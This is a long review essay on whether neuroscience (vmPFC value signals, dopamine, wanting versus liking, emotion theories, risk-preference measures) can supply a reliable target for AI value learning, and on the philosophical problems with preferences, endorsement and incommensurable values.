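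Completeness is also hard to calculate for major life decisions. To estimate the best achievable error, researchers need many choices made in similar circumstances, such as thousands of people's choices between the same two gambles. But few people decide more than once whether to emigrate, and their circumstances differ in ways that no dataset fully records. If a model predicted such decisions badly, researchers could not easily tell whether it had missed something or the decisions were unpredictable.

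Surveys that follow the same people for decades could provide a partial test. Researchers could fit a model to people's answers and smaller choices, publish its predictions about who will retire early, change career or move closer to family, and later compare those predictions with what people did. They could also fit a model to one kind of decision, such as choices about money, and test it on another, such as choices about family. This would be slow and the scores would probably be low, but it would test the kind of generalisation that value learning requires.

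## Whether different methods agree on what is being measured

Brain activity that forecasts which films will be funded could reflect how much people value the films or only how exciting they find them. Accurate forecasts are not enough to tell which, because exciting films also tend to attract money. This is a question of construct validity, or whether a measure captures what it is supposed to measure rather than something correlated with it.

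Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a test of construct validity in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959). Researchers measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate (convergent validity), and measures of different traits should not correlate too strongly (discriminant validity). For example, researchers might measure impatience and dislike of risk, each by a questionnaire and by choices about money. If the two measures of impatience correlate at 0.6, and the impatience questionnaire correlates at only 0.1 with choices about risk, the measures seem to capture separate traits. But if the two questionnaires correlate at 0.6 with each other and at only 0.1 with choices measuring the same trait, they probably capture something about how people fill in questionnaires.

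Agreement between methods is weak evidence when they share a flaw. Two bathroom scales with the same faulty spring will give the same wrong weight. Most brain studies of value share an assumption that could cause this problem, because they look for activity that rises and falls with the value researchers infer from people's choices or ratings. As with the pictures of appealing snacks, the studies could all produce matching results while measuring attention instead of value.

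### The value signal in the vmPFC

Two large reviews of fMRI studies agree on where brain activity tracks value. *The valuation system* (Bartra, McGuire and Kable, 2013) combined 206 studies. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) rose with value in 56% of the 200 studies that found such an increase anywhere in the brain, and fell with value in only 16% of the 77 that found a decrease. The vmPFC responded to money and basic rewards, both when people were deciding and when they received the outcome. *Informatic parcellation of the network involved in the computation of subjective value* (Clithero and Rangel, 2014) used stricter criteria that left 81 studies, and also found value-related activity in the vmPFC, the ventral striatum and the posterior cingulate cortex.

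Two of the three reviews are not independent of each other, since both searched the same database for fMRI studies of reward, less than a year apart. *Economic value in the Brain* differs in combining only studies in which people bid for goods under rules that made honest bids the best strategy. It found the most agreement in the left vmPFC, so the result probably doesn't depend on one way of asking people what they want, although all three reviews rely on fMRI.

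Even if food and money activate the same region, the brain might not value them on a common scale, because separate groups of neurons in that region could respond to each. A stricter test is to train a computer program, called a decoder, to tell high from low value from brain activity in one kind of trial, then try it on another. In *Common Sense in Choice*, Shuster and Levy (2018) had 26 people choose between a small sum of money and lotteries that they either read or heard. A decoder trained on the lotteries people read could tell high from low value in the ones they heard, and vice versa. In the vmPFC it was right 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

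That figure is an average over only the spots where the decoder had already beaten chance, so it probably overstates how well the decoder works across the whole region. When Shuster and Levy searched the whole brain, they also got about 59% in parts of the insula, the thalamus and the amygdala, none of which researchers usually describe as the place where the brain compares values. The convergent evidence is therefore better than the discriminant evidence, because the decoder found something common to sight and sound, but it also found it outside the vmPFC, and it may not have been value.

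A decoder trained on one kind of decision can also fail on another. Piva, Velnoskey and colleagues (2019), in *The dorsomedial prefrontal cortex computes task-invariant relative subjective value*, scanned people as they made choices about delayed or risky money, for themselves and for someone else. Overall vmPFC activity rose with the difference in value between the chosen and rejected options in both tasks. But a decoder worked across tasks, and across choices for oneself and for others, only in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, which lies above the vmPFC.

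### Rival explanations of the signal

The vmPFC may track salience rather than value. Salience is how much something matters, whether it is good or bad. A prize of $100 is both more valuable and more salient than a prize of $1, so a study that uses only rewards cannot separate the two. Including penalties helps because a large loss has low value but high salience. Bartra and colleagues found that the insula and much of the striatum responded more both to larger rewards and to larger penalties, as a salience signal should. The vmPFC did not show this pattern. But only 37 studies had usable results for penalties, and these did not reliably show that vmPFC activity falls as a penalty grows.

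*Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* (Zhang, Fanning and colleagues, 2017) tested rewards and penalties together by showing 18 people cues for winning money, losing money, seeing a pleasant face or getting an electric shock. Activity in the vmPFC tracked how pleasant people found the cue and did not significantly track salience, while activity in the ventral striatum tracked both. The most consistent finding among the 70 teams that analysed one set of scans was also that vmPFC activity fell as possible losses grew. Salience is therefore a poor explanation of the vmPFC signal, but it seriously complicates reading value from the ventral striatum.

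Confidence is harder to rule out. People are usually confident both when they accept a very good offer and when they refuse a very bad one, so confidence can be high when value is low. In *Subjective value then confidence in human ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, Shapiro and Grafton (2020) offered 28 people money paired with painful shocks. Of the two, vmPFC activity tracked value while people considered an offer and confidence when they committed to a decision. A machine that used the later activity as a measure of value could therefore rate a firmly refused offer as a good one.

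The signal might also reflect how well an option suits the person's current goal. In most experiments the goal is to pick the best option, so the most valuable option also suits the goal best. In *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates of value-based decision-making* (2019), Romy Frömer, Carolyn Dean Wolf and Amitai Shenhav sometimes asked people to pick the worst option instead. Activity in the brain's supposed value regions then mostly tracked how well the options fitted the instruction, although the researchers also found separate reward signals. Similarly, in *Distinct contributions of prefrontal, parietal, and cingulate signals to exploratory decisions*, a medial prefrontal signal tracked the value of whatever people were about to do, whether accepting an option or continuing to explore. This seems to be the most damaging alternative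 for value learning, because someone looking for the most offensive joke in a list might produce a strong signal for a joke they hate.

A fourth possibility is that the vmPFC contains a kind of map. As an animal moves around a room, some of its brain cells fire at points that form a regular triangular grid. People may use a similar code for abstract spaces, such as one whose axes are the size of a reward and the delay before it. In *Subjective value, not a grid-like code, describes neural activity* (2021), Lee, Yu and colleagues showed that such a code could in theory produce the vmPFC activity that others had attributed to value. They then tested both explanations on a large set of scans of people choosing between sooner and later rewards. The grid code failed the tests, and value described the activity better.

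Later studies disagree about where the grid-like code appears. *Grid-like entorhinal representation of an abstract value space during prospective decision making* found one in the entorhinal cortex, a region involved in navigation, but not in the vmPFC. Orloff (2025) used fMRI of the entorhinal and medial prefrontal cortex and reported one for rewards that varied in amount and probability. *A cognitive map for value-guided choice in ventromedial prefrontal cortex* found that vmPFC neurons carried both a grid-like code and the value of the chosen option. The 2021 test showed that value is the better description for at least one common kind of choice, but if both codes are present, it did not rule out a grid-like code in general.

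Papageorgiou, Sallet and colleagues (2017), in *Inverted activity patterns in ventromedial prefrontal cortex during value-guided decision-making*, scanned macaques and found that vmPFC activity reflected the value of their choices, as in humans, but with the opposite sign. Researchers therefore cannot assume that recordings from monkeys' neurons explain what human scans show.

### What happens after damage

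Scans show only that vmPFC activity accompanies valuation, but studies of people with brain damage can test whether the region is needed for it. If people relied on the vmPFC to place options on a common scale, damage to it should make their choices inconsistent. For example, they might choose tea over coffee and coffee over juice, but juice over tea.

Earlier studies had found more of these cycles in people with vmPFC damage. But someone whose ranking is consistent on average can also produce a cycle by sometimes changing their mind. Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, separated the two explanations by offering the same pairs of artworks, chocolate bars and gambles 15 times each. They tested whether each person's choices could have come from a mixture of consistent rankings. The test is demanding, since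 only about 5% of possible patterns of choice pass it.

None of the 13 people with vmPFC damage significantly failed the test in any category. The few failures were all among people with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobe or no damage. People with vmPFC damage did choose more variably. On a second set of items, about 10% of their choices formed cycles, compared with 9% for people with other frontal damage and 6% for healthy people, so the extra cycles were not specific to vmPFC damage.

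*Economic and social values in the brain*, a review by Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc (2023), found that vmPFC damage has small effects on consistency, and that some studies find none. Results for risk-taking and impatience are also mixed. There is better evidence that people need the region to update what they have learned, for instance to stop choosing a cue for a food they have just eaten enough of. *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making*, by Manohar, Lockwood and colleagues (2021), studied 18 people with medial prefrontal damage who bet on their own choices, and found them less biased than healthy people.

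Animal research on the neighbouring orbitofrontal cortex is also inconclusive. According to *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, electrical stimulation there can change an animal's choices, but studies that damaged or silenced the region gave conflicting results, and interfering with several other regions also affects choice.

These findings count against treating the vmPFC as the only place where a person's values are stored. They do not refute a common value signal, because other regions may also carry it and compensate for the damage. Consistent choices are weak evidence for a common currency, since a ranking of tea, coffee and juice would produce them without any record of how much better tea is than coffee.

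### Reading value from activity

Most of these studies start with a known value and measure the brain activity that accompanies it. A machine trained on brain data would have to infer the value from the activity. Neuroscientists call this reverse inference, and it is unreliable when a region can be active for many reasons.

Suppose a region is active in 60% of the moments when a person is valuing something and 30% of the moments when they are not. If people spend half their time valuing things, the probability that a person is valuing something when the region is active is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.15), or 67%. If they spend only a fifth of their time valuing things, the probability falls to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.24), or 33%, even though the scanner data are identical.

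Activity in the vmPFC does not necessarily show that a person is valuing something. Acikalin, Gorgolewski and Poldrack (2017), in *A Coordinate-Based Meta-Analysis of Overlaps in Regional Specialization and Functional Connectivity*, combined 466 experiments and found that the value network overlaps considerably in the vmPFC with the default mode network, a set of regions that become more active when people are not occupied with a task. vmPFC activity in someone daydreaming could therefore look like activity in someone who has just seen something they want. An experimenter can rule out some explanations by controlling what the person sees and does, but a machine in daily use could not.

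### Whether the brain computes value at all

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, argue that the brain may not normally compute economic value anywhere, where value means a single number that can be given to any good and does not depend on the alternatives. They point out that economists treat value as a convenient description. People may choose as if they had computed values, just as an expert billiards player makes shots as if by calculating angles but need not know any geometry.

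People can often choose without such a number. Someone looking for a flat might take the cheapest one, and compare neighbourhoods only if the rents are similar. People can also learn what to do without learning what each option is worth. Hayden and Niv describe a learner with four possible actions that yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The learner strengthens an action whenever the result is better than expected. It may end up always taking the third action, with strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It then gets as much juice as possible, but the strengths do not show that the fourth action is just as good or that the second is better than the first.

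Hayden and Niv cite an experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues (2015) as evidence that people learn in this way. Participants learned which of two options won money more often and which of two others lost money less often. Later, they tended to choose the better of the losing options over the worse of the winning ones. That makes sense if they had learned "choose this one" and not what it was worth. Palminteri's team instead proposed that people do learn values, but measure them relative to the other outcomes available.

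Recordings from neurons also suggest that the signal is relative. In an early study, orbitofrontal neurons in monkeys responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better, and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv think this looks more like the result of a comparison than an input to one. They add that value, as researchers estimate it, summarizes a person's choices, so anything that influences choice will correlate with it. There is no independent way to check whether a neuron tracks value or merely preference.

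In the most detailed reply, *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, Sripada (2026) accepts many of these observations but argues that value still plays a role. The juice learner needed some measure of how good each result was to know which actions to strengthen, and that measure had to cover food, safety and everything else the learner cares about. So a common currency can be at work while someone learns, even if it plays no part when they choose. Sripada gives a similar answer about shortcuts such as comparing flats by rent. People seem to learn which shortcuts are worth using in which situations, and experiments suggest they do so by weighing accuracy against time and effort.

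This defends the theory well but does not help much with value learning. If the currency operates only during learning, a scan taken at the moment of choice will not reveal it. If it measures how useful a shortcut is, it does not measure what the flat is worth. A designer needs a signal of how much a person values each option, but Sripada concedes that people who use a shortcut do not choose directly on that basis.

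Hayden and Niv proposed a test of whether a neural signal represents value on a fixed scale. If it does, the response to a new combination of two cues, each predicting 0.1 millilitres of juice, should resemble the response to one cue predicting 0.2 millilitres. To their knowledge, nobody had done this test. In the nearest human equivalent, Cross, Webb and O'Doherty (2025, *Is the whole the sum of its parts?*) scanned 14 people over three days while they considered single goods and bundles of two. People bid less for a bundle than the sum of their bids for its items. On average, two items worth $4 each were worth about $6.70 together, so the researchers compared brain activity with the bids for the bundles rather than with the summed bids.

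The same regions responded to single goods and bundles, and decoders trained on single goods could predict the value of bundles from vmPFC activity, which supports a shared code. But a model that rescaled value separately for single goods and for bundles fitted the vmPFC signal better. The average bid was about $3.30 for a single item and at least $4.90 for each type of bundle, so $4 was above average for an item but below average for a bundle. A $4 item would therefore tend to produce a stronger signal than a $4 bundle, though the person would pay the same for either. A machine could use such a signal to rank similar options seen together, but not to compare very different options, such as a sandwich and a house.

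### What dopamine signals

The evidence that dopamine cells signal reward prediction errors comes from methods with different weaknesses. Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded the cells in monkeys and found that their response moved from the juice to the cue that predicted it. Recordings alone could not show that the response causes learning, but Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues (2013) tested this in *A causal link between prediction errors, dopamine neurons and learning*. Rats that already know that one cue predicts sugar water normally learn little about a second cue presented with the first, because the sugar water doesn't surprise them. When the researchers used light to activate dopamine cells as the sugar water arrived, the rats did learn about the second cue. Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues (2006) found that people made better choices between rewarding options on a drug that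 raises dopamine than on a drug that blocks it.

These results all fit the theory, but other theories might fit them too. In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, Huijeong Jeong and colleagues (2022) proposed that an animal learns by looking back from an important outcome to find what usually came before it, rather than looking forward from a cue to what it predicts, as in the standard account. In their theory, dopamine marks an event as important enough to explain. The two accounts often predict the same dopamine activity, so the researchers looked for cases where they differ. In one, mice received drops of sugar water at random times. If dopamine signaled a standard prediction error, the responses should not have grown as the mice got used to this, but they did, as the new account predicted.

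Defenders of prediction errors have since replied with a test. Lechen Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, taught mice that a smell predicted a reward, then gave them extra rewards at other times. The dopamine response to the smell shrank when the extra rewards came without warning, but not when a different smell preceded them. The original smell preceded the same small share of rewards in both cases, so an account based on looking back from a reward to what preceded it has trouble explaining the difference. A prediction-error model explained it if the model included the animal's expectations between trials.

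The dispute continues. Dennis Burke and colleagues (2026), some of whom proposed the 2022 account, found that mice needed about a tenth as many rewards to learn a cue when the rewards were ten times as far apart. Standard models that learn a fixed amount from each reward do not predict this, although a defender of those models could let the learning rate depend on timing.

Other recent work suggests that there is no single dopamine signal. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet and colleagues (2025) recorded dopamine in mice that had learned to go left or right in response to sounds. In the tail of the striatum, the signal reflected how unusual the action was for that animal in that situation, regardless of reward. If a mouse goes left nine times out of ten on hearing a sound, going left again produces a small signal and going right a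 large one. Such a signal could build habits by strengthening whatever the animal often does. *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain* (Masset et al., 2025) found that individual dopamine cells discount future rewards at different rates, which makes it harder to infer a reward function with one discount factor from their activity.

For value learning, where a recording is made therefore matters as much as which chemical is recorded. Someone who treated dopamine in the tail of the striatum as a reward would teach a machine that people value whatever they rarely do. The case for prediction errors is good in the most-studied parts of the striatum, and even under the 2022 account, dopamine there helps animals learn about things that matter to them. The accounts differ on what the dopamine measurement means, and a designer would need to know that before using it in a formula.

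### Innate or constructed emotions

Sarma and Hay's list of seven drives depends on Panksepp's view that evolution built a separate circuit for each basic emotion. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett disagrees. In her theory of constructed emotion, the brain interprets sensations from the body using concepts the person has learned. A racing heart can become fear, anger or excitement, depending on the situation and the person's concepts. Sarma and colleagues said replication alone would not settle this dispute, and the two theories make different predictions.

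| Test | Innate systems | Constructed emotions |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulate one circuit in many people and situations | The same kind of feeling each time | Feelings that depend on the situation and the person |
| Damage one circuit | One emotion fades and the others remain | No emotion disappears cleanly by itself |
| Compare many instances of fear | A core that all instances share | Wide variation, with no feature common to all |
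| Compare cultures | The same basic feelings under different names | Some differences in the feelings themselves |

Evidence from brain stimulation in animals favours Panksepp. Dayu Lin and colleagues (2011) activated a small group of cells in the hypothalamus of male mice, and the mice attacked females and even an inflated glove. Animals will also work to switch some kinds of stimulation on and others off, which suggests that the stimulation feels good or bad to them. Barrett can accept that circuits for attack and defence exist but deny that they amount to anger and fear. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux similarly distinguishes circuits that detect and respond to threats from the conscious feeling of fear.

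Human brain scans offer more support to Barrett, though not consistently. Kristen Lindquist and colleagues (2012), in *The brain basis of emotion*, reviewed many imaging studies and found little evidence that any emotion has its own brain region. But Tor Wager and colleagues (2015), including Barrett, could identify which of five emotions a study involved from its overall pattern of brain activity about 66% of the time, compared with about 20% by chance. Supporters of innate emotions can treat such patterns as signatures. Barrett replies that a pattern can distinguish two categories on average without appearing in any single case, just as no family needs to have the average number of children. fMRI is also a poor test of Panksepp's theory, because the circuits it proposes are mostly small and deep in the brain.

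Studies of people with brain damage have not settled the matter either. Justin Feinstein and colleagues (2013) studied three people who had lost the amygdala on both sides of the brain. One was well known for showing no fear of snakes or haunted houses, yet all three panicked when they inhaled air rich in carbon dioxide. Panksepp's supporters can explain this result by saying that suffocation triggers a different circuit, and Barrett's supporters can explain it by saying that fear was never located in a single part of the brain.

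Campbell and Fiske's test would be fairer. Researchers could provoke fear, anger and grief in the same people in several different ways, and measure each emotion by self-report, behaviour, bodily changes and recordings from deep in the brain. If Panksepp is right, the measures of fear should agree with one another, whatever provoked it, and differ from the measures of anger. Erika Siegel and colleagues (2018) did part of this for bodily changes by combining many earlier studies in *Emotion fingerprints or emotion populations?*. Measures such as heart rate varied a great deal within each emotion and showed no consistent pattern for it. The test still needs stimulation of the deep circuits in people who can describe what they feel. Surgeons sometimes stimulate such areas while treating patients, but there are few reports, and the patients are ill and know they are in a hospital.

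The starting guess a machine should use depends on whether Panksepp or Barrett is right. If Panksepp is right, seven drives are a reasonable guess about anyone in any culture. If Barrett is right, what everyone shares may be little more than feeling good or bad and being calm or agitated, and a machine would have to learn the rest from the concepts of the people it serves. A designer who does not want to commit to either theory could give some probability to both, which is possible for a starting guess but much harder for a reward function.

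### Measures of risk preference

The same problem affects measures of individuals that do not involve the brain. Shuster and Levy estimated each person's attitude to risk twice, once from lotteries people read and once from lotteries they heard. The two estimates correlated at 0.97. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because both estimates came from the same task with the same sums and probabilities, and the researchers had sent home people whose attitude to risk changed a lot between sessions.

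Different methods agree far less well. Renato Frey and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of risk-taking. Some were questionnaires about how willing people are to take risks, some were gambles and games for money, and some asked how often people did risky things such as smoking. The questionnaires correlated only weakly with the gambles and games. The questionnaires did share a general factor, which was stable over six months and related to the risky things people reported doing.

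Unreliable measurement explains part of the disagreement but probably not most of it. A gambling task with a reliability of 0.5 and a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.8 would still correlate at about 0.63 if they measured the same trait. A weak correlation therefore suggests they measure largely different things. A person may accept a bet in a laboratory because they enjoy the game or find the arithmetic easy, and neither reason has much to do with whether they would ride a motorcycle.

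Alexandra Bagaïni and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion on a much larger scale in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity of risk preference measures*. They examined the stability of 358 measures with data from 579,114 people. Self-reports were more stable over time than gambles and similar tasks, but the measures agreed only weakly with one another, and the researchers question whether all the measures capture the same thing.

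Most of the evidence about real behaviour in this research is self-reported, as questionnaire answers are, so it is a weak reason for a machine to trust questionnaires over gambles. Someone who likes to think of themselves as daring may exaggerate both their willingness to take risks and the number of risks they have taken, so the two can agree partly because both are self-reports. Records that do not depend on the person's own account, such as bank transactions or insurance claims, would be a better test.

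Until researchers have done more of that work, a machine should not apply a single "risk preference" score across different parts of a person's life. The high reliability of loss aversion in Mkrtchian and colleagues' gambling task shows only that the task measures something stable. An assistant that manages someone's pension would do better to ask about the pension, look at how the person has handled savings before, and ask again if the person's answers and past behavior conflict.

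## Whether what the brain pursues is what people value

A model of human values that passed every test so far would be a good account of what moves people to act, but it might not capture what they value. It could correctly predict that a smoker who is trying to quit will buy another packet, and the smoker could still object that it has their values wrong.

### Wanting without liking

In the 1980s, most neuroscientists thought dopamine produced the pleasure of a reward. Kent Berridge tested this by watching rats' faces. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter. A researcher can therefore judge whether a rat likes a taste without observing whether it seeks the taste out.

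*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes experiments on dopamine in rats. Drugs that block dopamine did not change how rats reacted to sweetness. Rats that had lost 98% to 99% of the dopamine in the striatum never ate or drank voluntarily, but they still licked their lips when researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue or eat more food, but they did not seem to like it any more than before. Berridge concluded that dopamine produces wanting, a pull toward rewards and the cues that predict them, and that other brain systems produce liking. Wanting in this sense can be unconscious, and it can conflict with what a person has decided to do.

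Researchers can make a rat want something painful. In *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020) used light to activate cells in the amygdala whenever a rat encountered one particular thing. Rats came to pursue only sugar or only cocaine, depending on which was paired with the stimulation. Rats whose stimulation was paired with an electrified rod kept returning to touch it despite the shocks, and would climb over a barrier to reach it. Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, produced the same attraction by activating only amygdala cells with one type of dopamine receptor. In a fear-learning test, however, Warlow and colleagues found that the stimulation made rats more defensive, so activity in these cells is not a sign of value in every situation.

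Studies of people also suggest that wanting can change without liking. Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine cells, but patients rate milkshakes as highly as other people do, even when they are apathetic about getting one. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018), a drug that raises dopamine does not increase ordinary people's ratings of pleasure. In one experiment that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users could press a button for saline or a button for a dose of cocaine too small to feel. They said both buttons gave a placebo and that they pressed them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. In another study, people who developed an alcohol problem over ten years wanted alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and steady. *Investigating mood-modification, withdrawal, and sensitization in compulsive sexual behaviour* (2024)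 also found more wanting, but no more liking, in people with that condition.

Robinson and Berridge are defending their own theory of addiction, and other researchers put more weight on withdrawal, habit or weak self-control. The separation of wanting from liking does not depend on which theory of addiction is right, but it may be less complete than Berridge's experiments suggest. *Ventral tegmental area dopaminergic action in music therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder* describes an experiment by Ferreri and colleagues in which raising dopamine increased people's pleasure in music and blocking it reduced that pleasure. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) argues that wanting normally follows how rewarding something is, and that the two often separate because drugs, disease or experimenters have interfered with dopamine. Salt appetite is an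 example of the normal case. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009) explains that an animal short of sodium both wants salt more and likes it more, and that a cue for salt it used to avoid becomes attractive.

Wanting is therefore probably a decent guide to liking in most everyday choices, but a machine could do the most harm in the exceptions. Up to 45% of Parkinson's patients who take drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors may develop strong new urges, for instance to gamble or shop. If a machine measured value by dopamine-driven pursuit, it would infer that a patient who developed an urge to gamble after a change of prescription had begun to value gambling. Rats are more attracted to a cue that leads to food half the time than to one that always does. If people are similar, a machine designed to increase pursuit would learn to make its rewards unpredictable,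 as slot machines do.

Measuring liking instead would correct some of these mistakes, but the people who developed an alcohol problem still liked alcohol as much as ever, so a machine that maximised liking would keep giving them drinks. It would also undervalue things that people care about but do not enjoy, such as sitting with a dying relative.

### Wants that people reject

In *Valence & Normativity*, Byrnes discusses a smoker who smokes because the idea of a cigarette is appealing. But the smoker also dislikes having the urge, because it gets in the way of quitting. The smoker wants to smoke but doesn't endorse the want, meaning that, on reflection, the smoker doesn't approve of having it. Many people would say that a machine should help the smoker quit.

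Endorsement is hard to measure because people's stated values lean toward what sounds good, even when they are sincere. Byrnes points out that announcing a plan to quit is a separate action from quitting, with its own rewards, such as a listener's approval. The discomfort of quitting comes later and has less influence on what the person says. He suggests checking how people react when they fall short of a value they claim to hold. Someone who claims to value being a good friend, but is a bad one, will usually feel guilty, deny it, make excuses or avoid thinking about it. If none of this happens, the person probably does not hold the value.

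Reflection may also have no single endpoint. Someone who comes to admire careful calculation will judge the next argument differently from someone who comes to admire trusting their gut. So two people who started out alike could end up with different values because they heard the same arguments in different orders. Byrnes thinks this is likely, though he offers no experimental evidence.

People can also endorse a want because of the conditions they live in. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) draws on work by Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum about how people adapt their preferences to what is available. A woman whose family never let her study may sincerely say that she does not want an education. A machine that accepted her answer would help to keep her from studying, but one that overruled her would be treating its model of her values as more accurate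 than her own account of them.

### Values as valence

Valence is how good or bad something seems to a person. If values are built entirely from valence, neuroscientists could in principle find them by measuring it. In the simple model Gordon Worley proposes in *Values, Valence, and Alignment*, many brain systems each respond to a situation with a positive or negative number, the brain combines the numbers, and the person prefers situations with higher totals. If the brain added them, leaving a party early might score +4 for relief from tiredness and −3 for offending the host, for a total of +1. Worley prefers this approach because it requires solving problems in neuroscience instead of philosophy, but he accepts that neuroscientists have yet to prove the theory behind it.

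The philosopher Peter Carruthers, whom Worley quotes, gives evidence that one brain network handles many kinds of good and bad. The painkiller Tylenol can dull grief and pleasure as well as physical pain. Moderate pain can feel pleasant to someone who expected worse.

Byrnes has a good argument for the importance of valence. He thinks that all moral reasoning depends on something that already seems good or bad, and that innate drives are the ultimate source of that feeling. Insisting that trousers must have an even number of belt loops, because otherwise the number would be odd, persuades nobody, since nobody minds an odd number. The claim that a policy would bring justice to the oppressed can persuade people because justice already seems good to them.

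He may be right, but that would not make valence a usable target. Byrnes compares valence to atoms, which make up bacteria but do not explain them. Valence belongs to thoughts, and people can think about the same thing in different ways. A trip to the gym seems good as a way to keep a New Year's resolution and bad as an hour in a loud, cold room. A machine would have to decide which thought counts, and the smoker's case depends entirely on that decision.

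The valence of a broad concept reveals even less about a person's values. Byrnes and a friend tend to agree about specific economic policies, but "capitalism" has good associations for Byrnes and bad ones for the friend. Comparing scans of their brain responses to the word might suggest a deep conflict of values that mostly disappears when they discuss what to do.

Researchers also disagree about what valence is. *We (Still!) Need to Talk About Valence* (2023) illustrates this with an informal survey of emotion researchers, and argues that studies often define and measure valence badly. *What Makes Emotions Positive or Negative?* argues that the concept holds back research on emotions and would be more useful for describing how people evaluate their own emotions. Used that way, valence would be closer to endorsement.

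### Values as concepts learned from other people

Another view, which draws on how language models learn, is that people learn concepts such as honesty and loyalty mainly from what others say, and that these concepts are only loosely tied to innate drives. Hunger and danger strongly direct behaviour, but drives give little guidance on which career a well-fed person in a safe country should choose. In such cases people ask themselves what they should do, and they have learned what "should" means from their culture.

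This view explains why people can change their values after reading a book, even though their drives stay the same. It also explains why opinions on logically unrelated political questions cluster together. If people often hear two opinions from the same side, their approval of one may spread to the other. If the view is right, brain research has little to add to what language models already learn about people's values from text.

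The main objection is that understanding a value is different from caring about it, since a con artist can understand honesty very well. In Byrnes's account, the caring comes from social drives such as the wish for admiration, which is why a mafioso can take pride in being immoral if his friends admire it. The two views are partly compatible, since drives could determine which learned concepts a person comes to care about. But if repetition can make an idea seem good, text also contains the effects of propaganda and advertising, and a machine would need some way to distinguish what people value from what others have trained them to approve of.

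### Values that explain other values

A machine can observe only a small share of what a person values. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of a scorpion in the bedroom. Most people have never had a chance to show how they feel about this, but anyone can guess, even for a complete stranger, because a scorpion threatens things that nearly everyone values. He argues that machines could make the same kind of inference, because people value many things for what they expect to follow from them:

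value of an outcome = its intrinsic value + the difference it makes to other things the person values

Suppose Miriam gets a flu vaccine. Having the flu is worth −100 to her, and she believes the vaccine cuts her risk from 20% to 8%. The vaccine is worth (−100 × 0.08) − (−100 × 0.20), or 12, even if it has no intrinsic value. A simpler learner might infer that Miriam finds vaccination rewarding and offer her a second dose. A learner that modeled her reason could predict that she would also avoid a coughing colleague, and that she would not care about the vaccine if she were already immune.

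The best argument for this approach is that it extends to new technologies and unprecedented disasters, where there is no past behaviour to learn from. De Font-Reaulx also says that neuroscience overwhelmingly supports the approach, but this is too strong, because Hayden and Niv question whether the brain computes values at all. Even if they are right, people do predict how strangers will react to scorpions.

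The method still needs some basic values to start from, and an error in those would spread to everything the machine inferred from them. If Miriam got the vaccine only because her employer required it, the machine would be wrong about her attitude to flu and to coughing colleagues. De Font-Reaulx also describes someone who values smoking only because they falsely believe it is nearly harmless, and he leaves open whether a machine should help that person smoke.

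### Whether preferences are the right target

Most research on value learning does not address these questions. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) examined 94 papers and found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences as a substitute.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think preferences are the wrong target for value learning. A preference shows that someone ranks one option above another but not why, so it is a poor guide to what they would want in a new situation. In their account, people evaluate options using concepts such as honesty, beauty and health, then weigh these evaluations against one another, if they can, and decide.

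Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead have each AI system follow standards that suit its role. The people affected by the system would negotiate these standards. A good general assistant, for instance, would admit uncertainty about its user's values, avoid manipulating the user and refuse to harm others. They argue that companies already do something like this. Raters who compare a chatbot's answers usually judge which is more helpful or less harmful, rather than which they would personally enjoy.

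Their argument is most convincing in cases where people change. Someone who takes up a new way of life may come to want different things without having corrected any mistake, so neither set of preferences is better informed. A machine that maximised current preferences might try to prevent the change, or steer the person toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. A rule against manipulation avoids this without settling which preferences are the true ones.

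However, somebody has to write the standards, and people disagree about what a good assistant should do when a smoker who wants to quit asks for cigarettes. The assistant must also learn what its user wants, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept. A well-tested psychological model would help with that, but it would no longer define the machine's goal.

### Values that do not fit on one scale

A reward function puts every outcome on a single scale. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, argue that people have no such scale. In their example, a university must choose between two job candidates. One has an h-index (a measure of how much other researchers cite a candidate) of 62 and a teaching score of 4 out of 10. The other has an h-index of 40 and a teaching score of 7. The university can compare them as researchers or as teachers, but Walasek and Brown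 think that no further quantity, such as "academic quality", determines whether 22 points of h-index outweigh 3 points of teaching.

They acknowledge that it is hard to prove that something does not exist, so they point to facts that would be puzzling if people had a universal scale. For example, how much people pay for pain relief depends strongly on how much money they have available. An economist could reply that money is worth less to people who have more of it. Adding a third option can also change how people choose between the first two, which makes sense if the new option changes which standard they have in mind.

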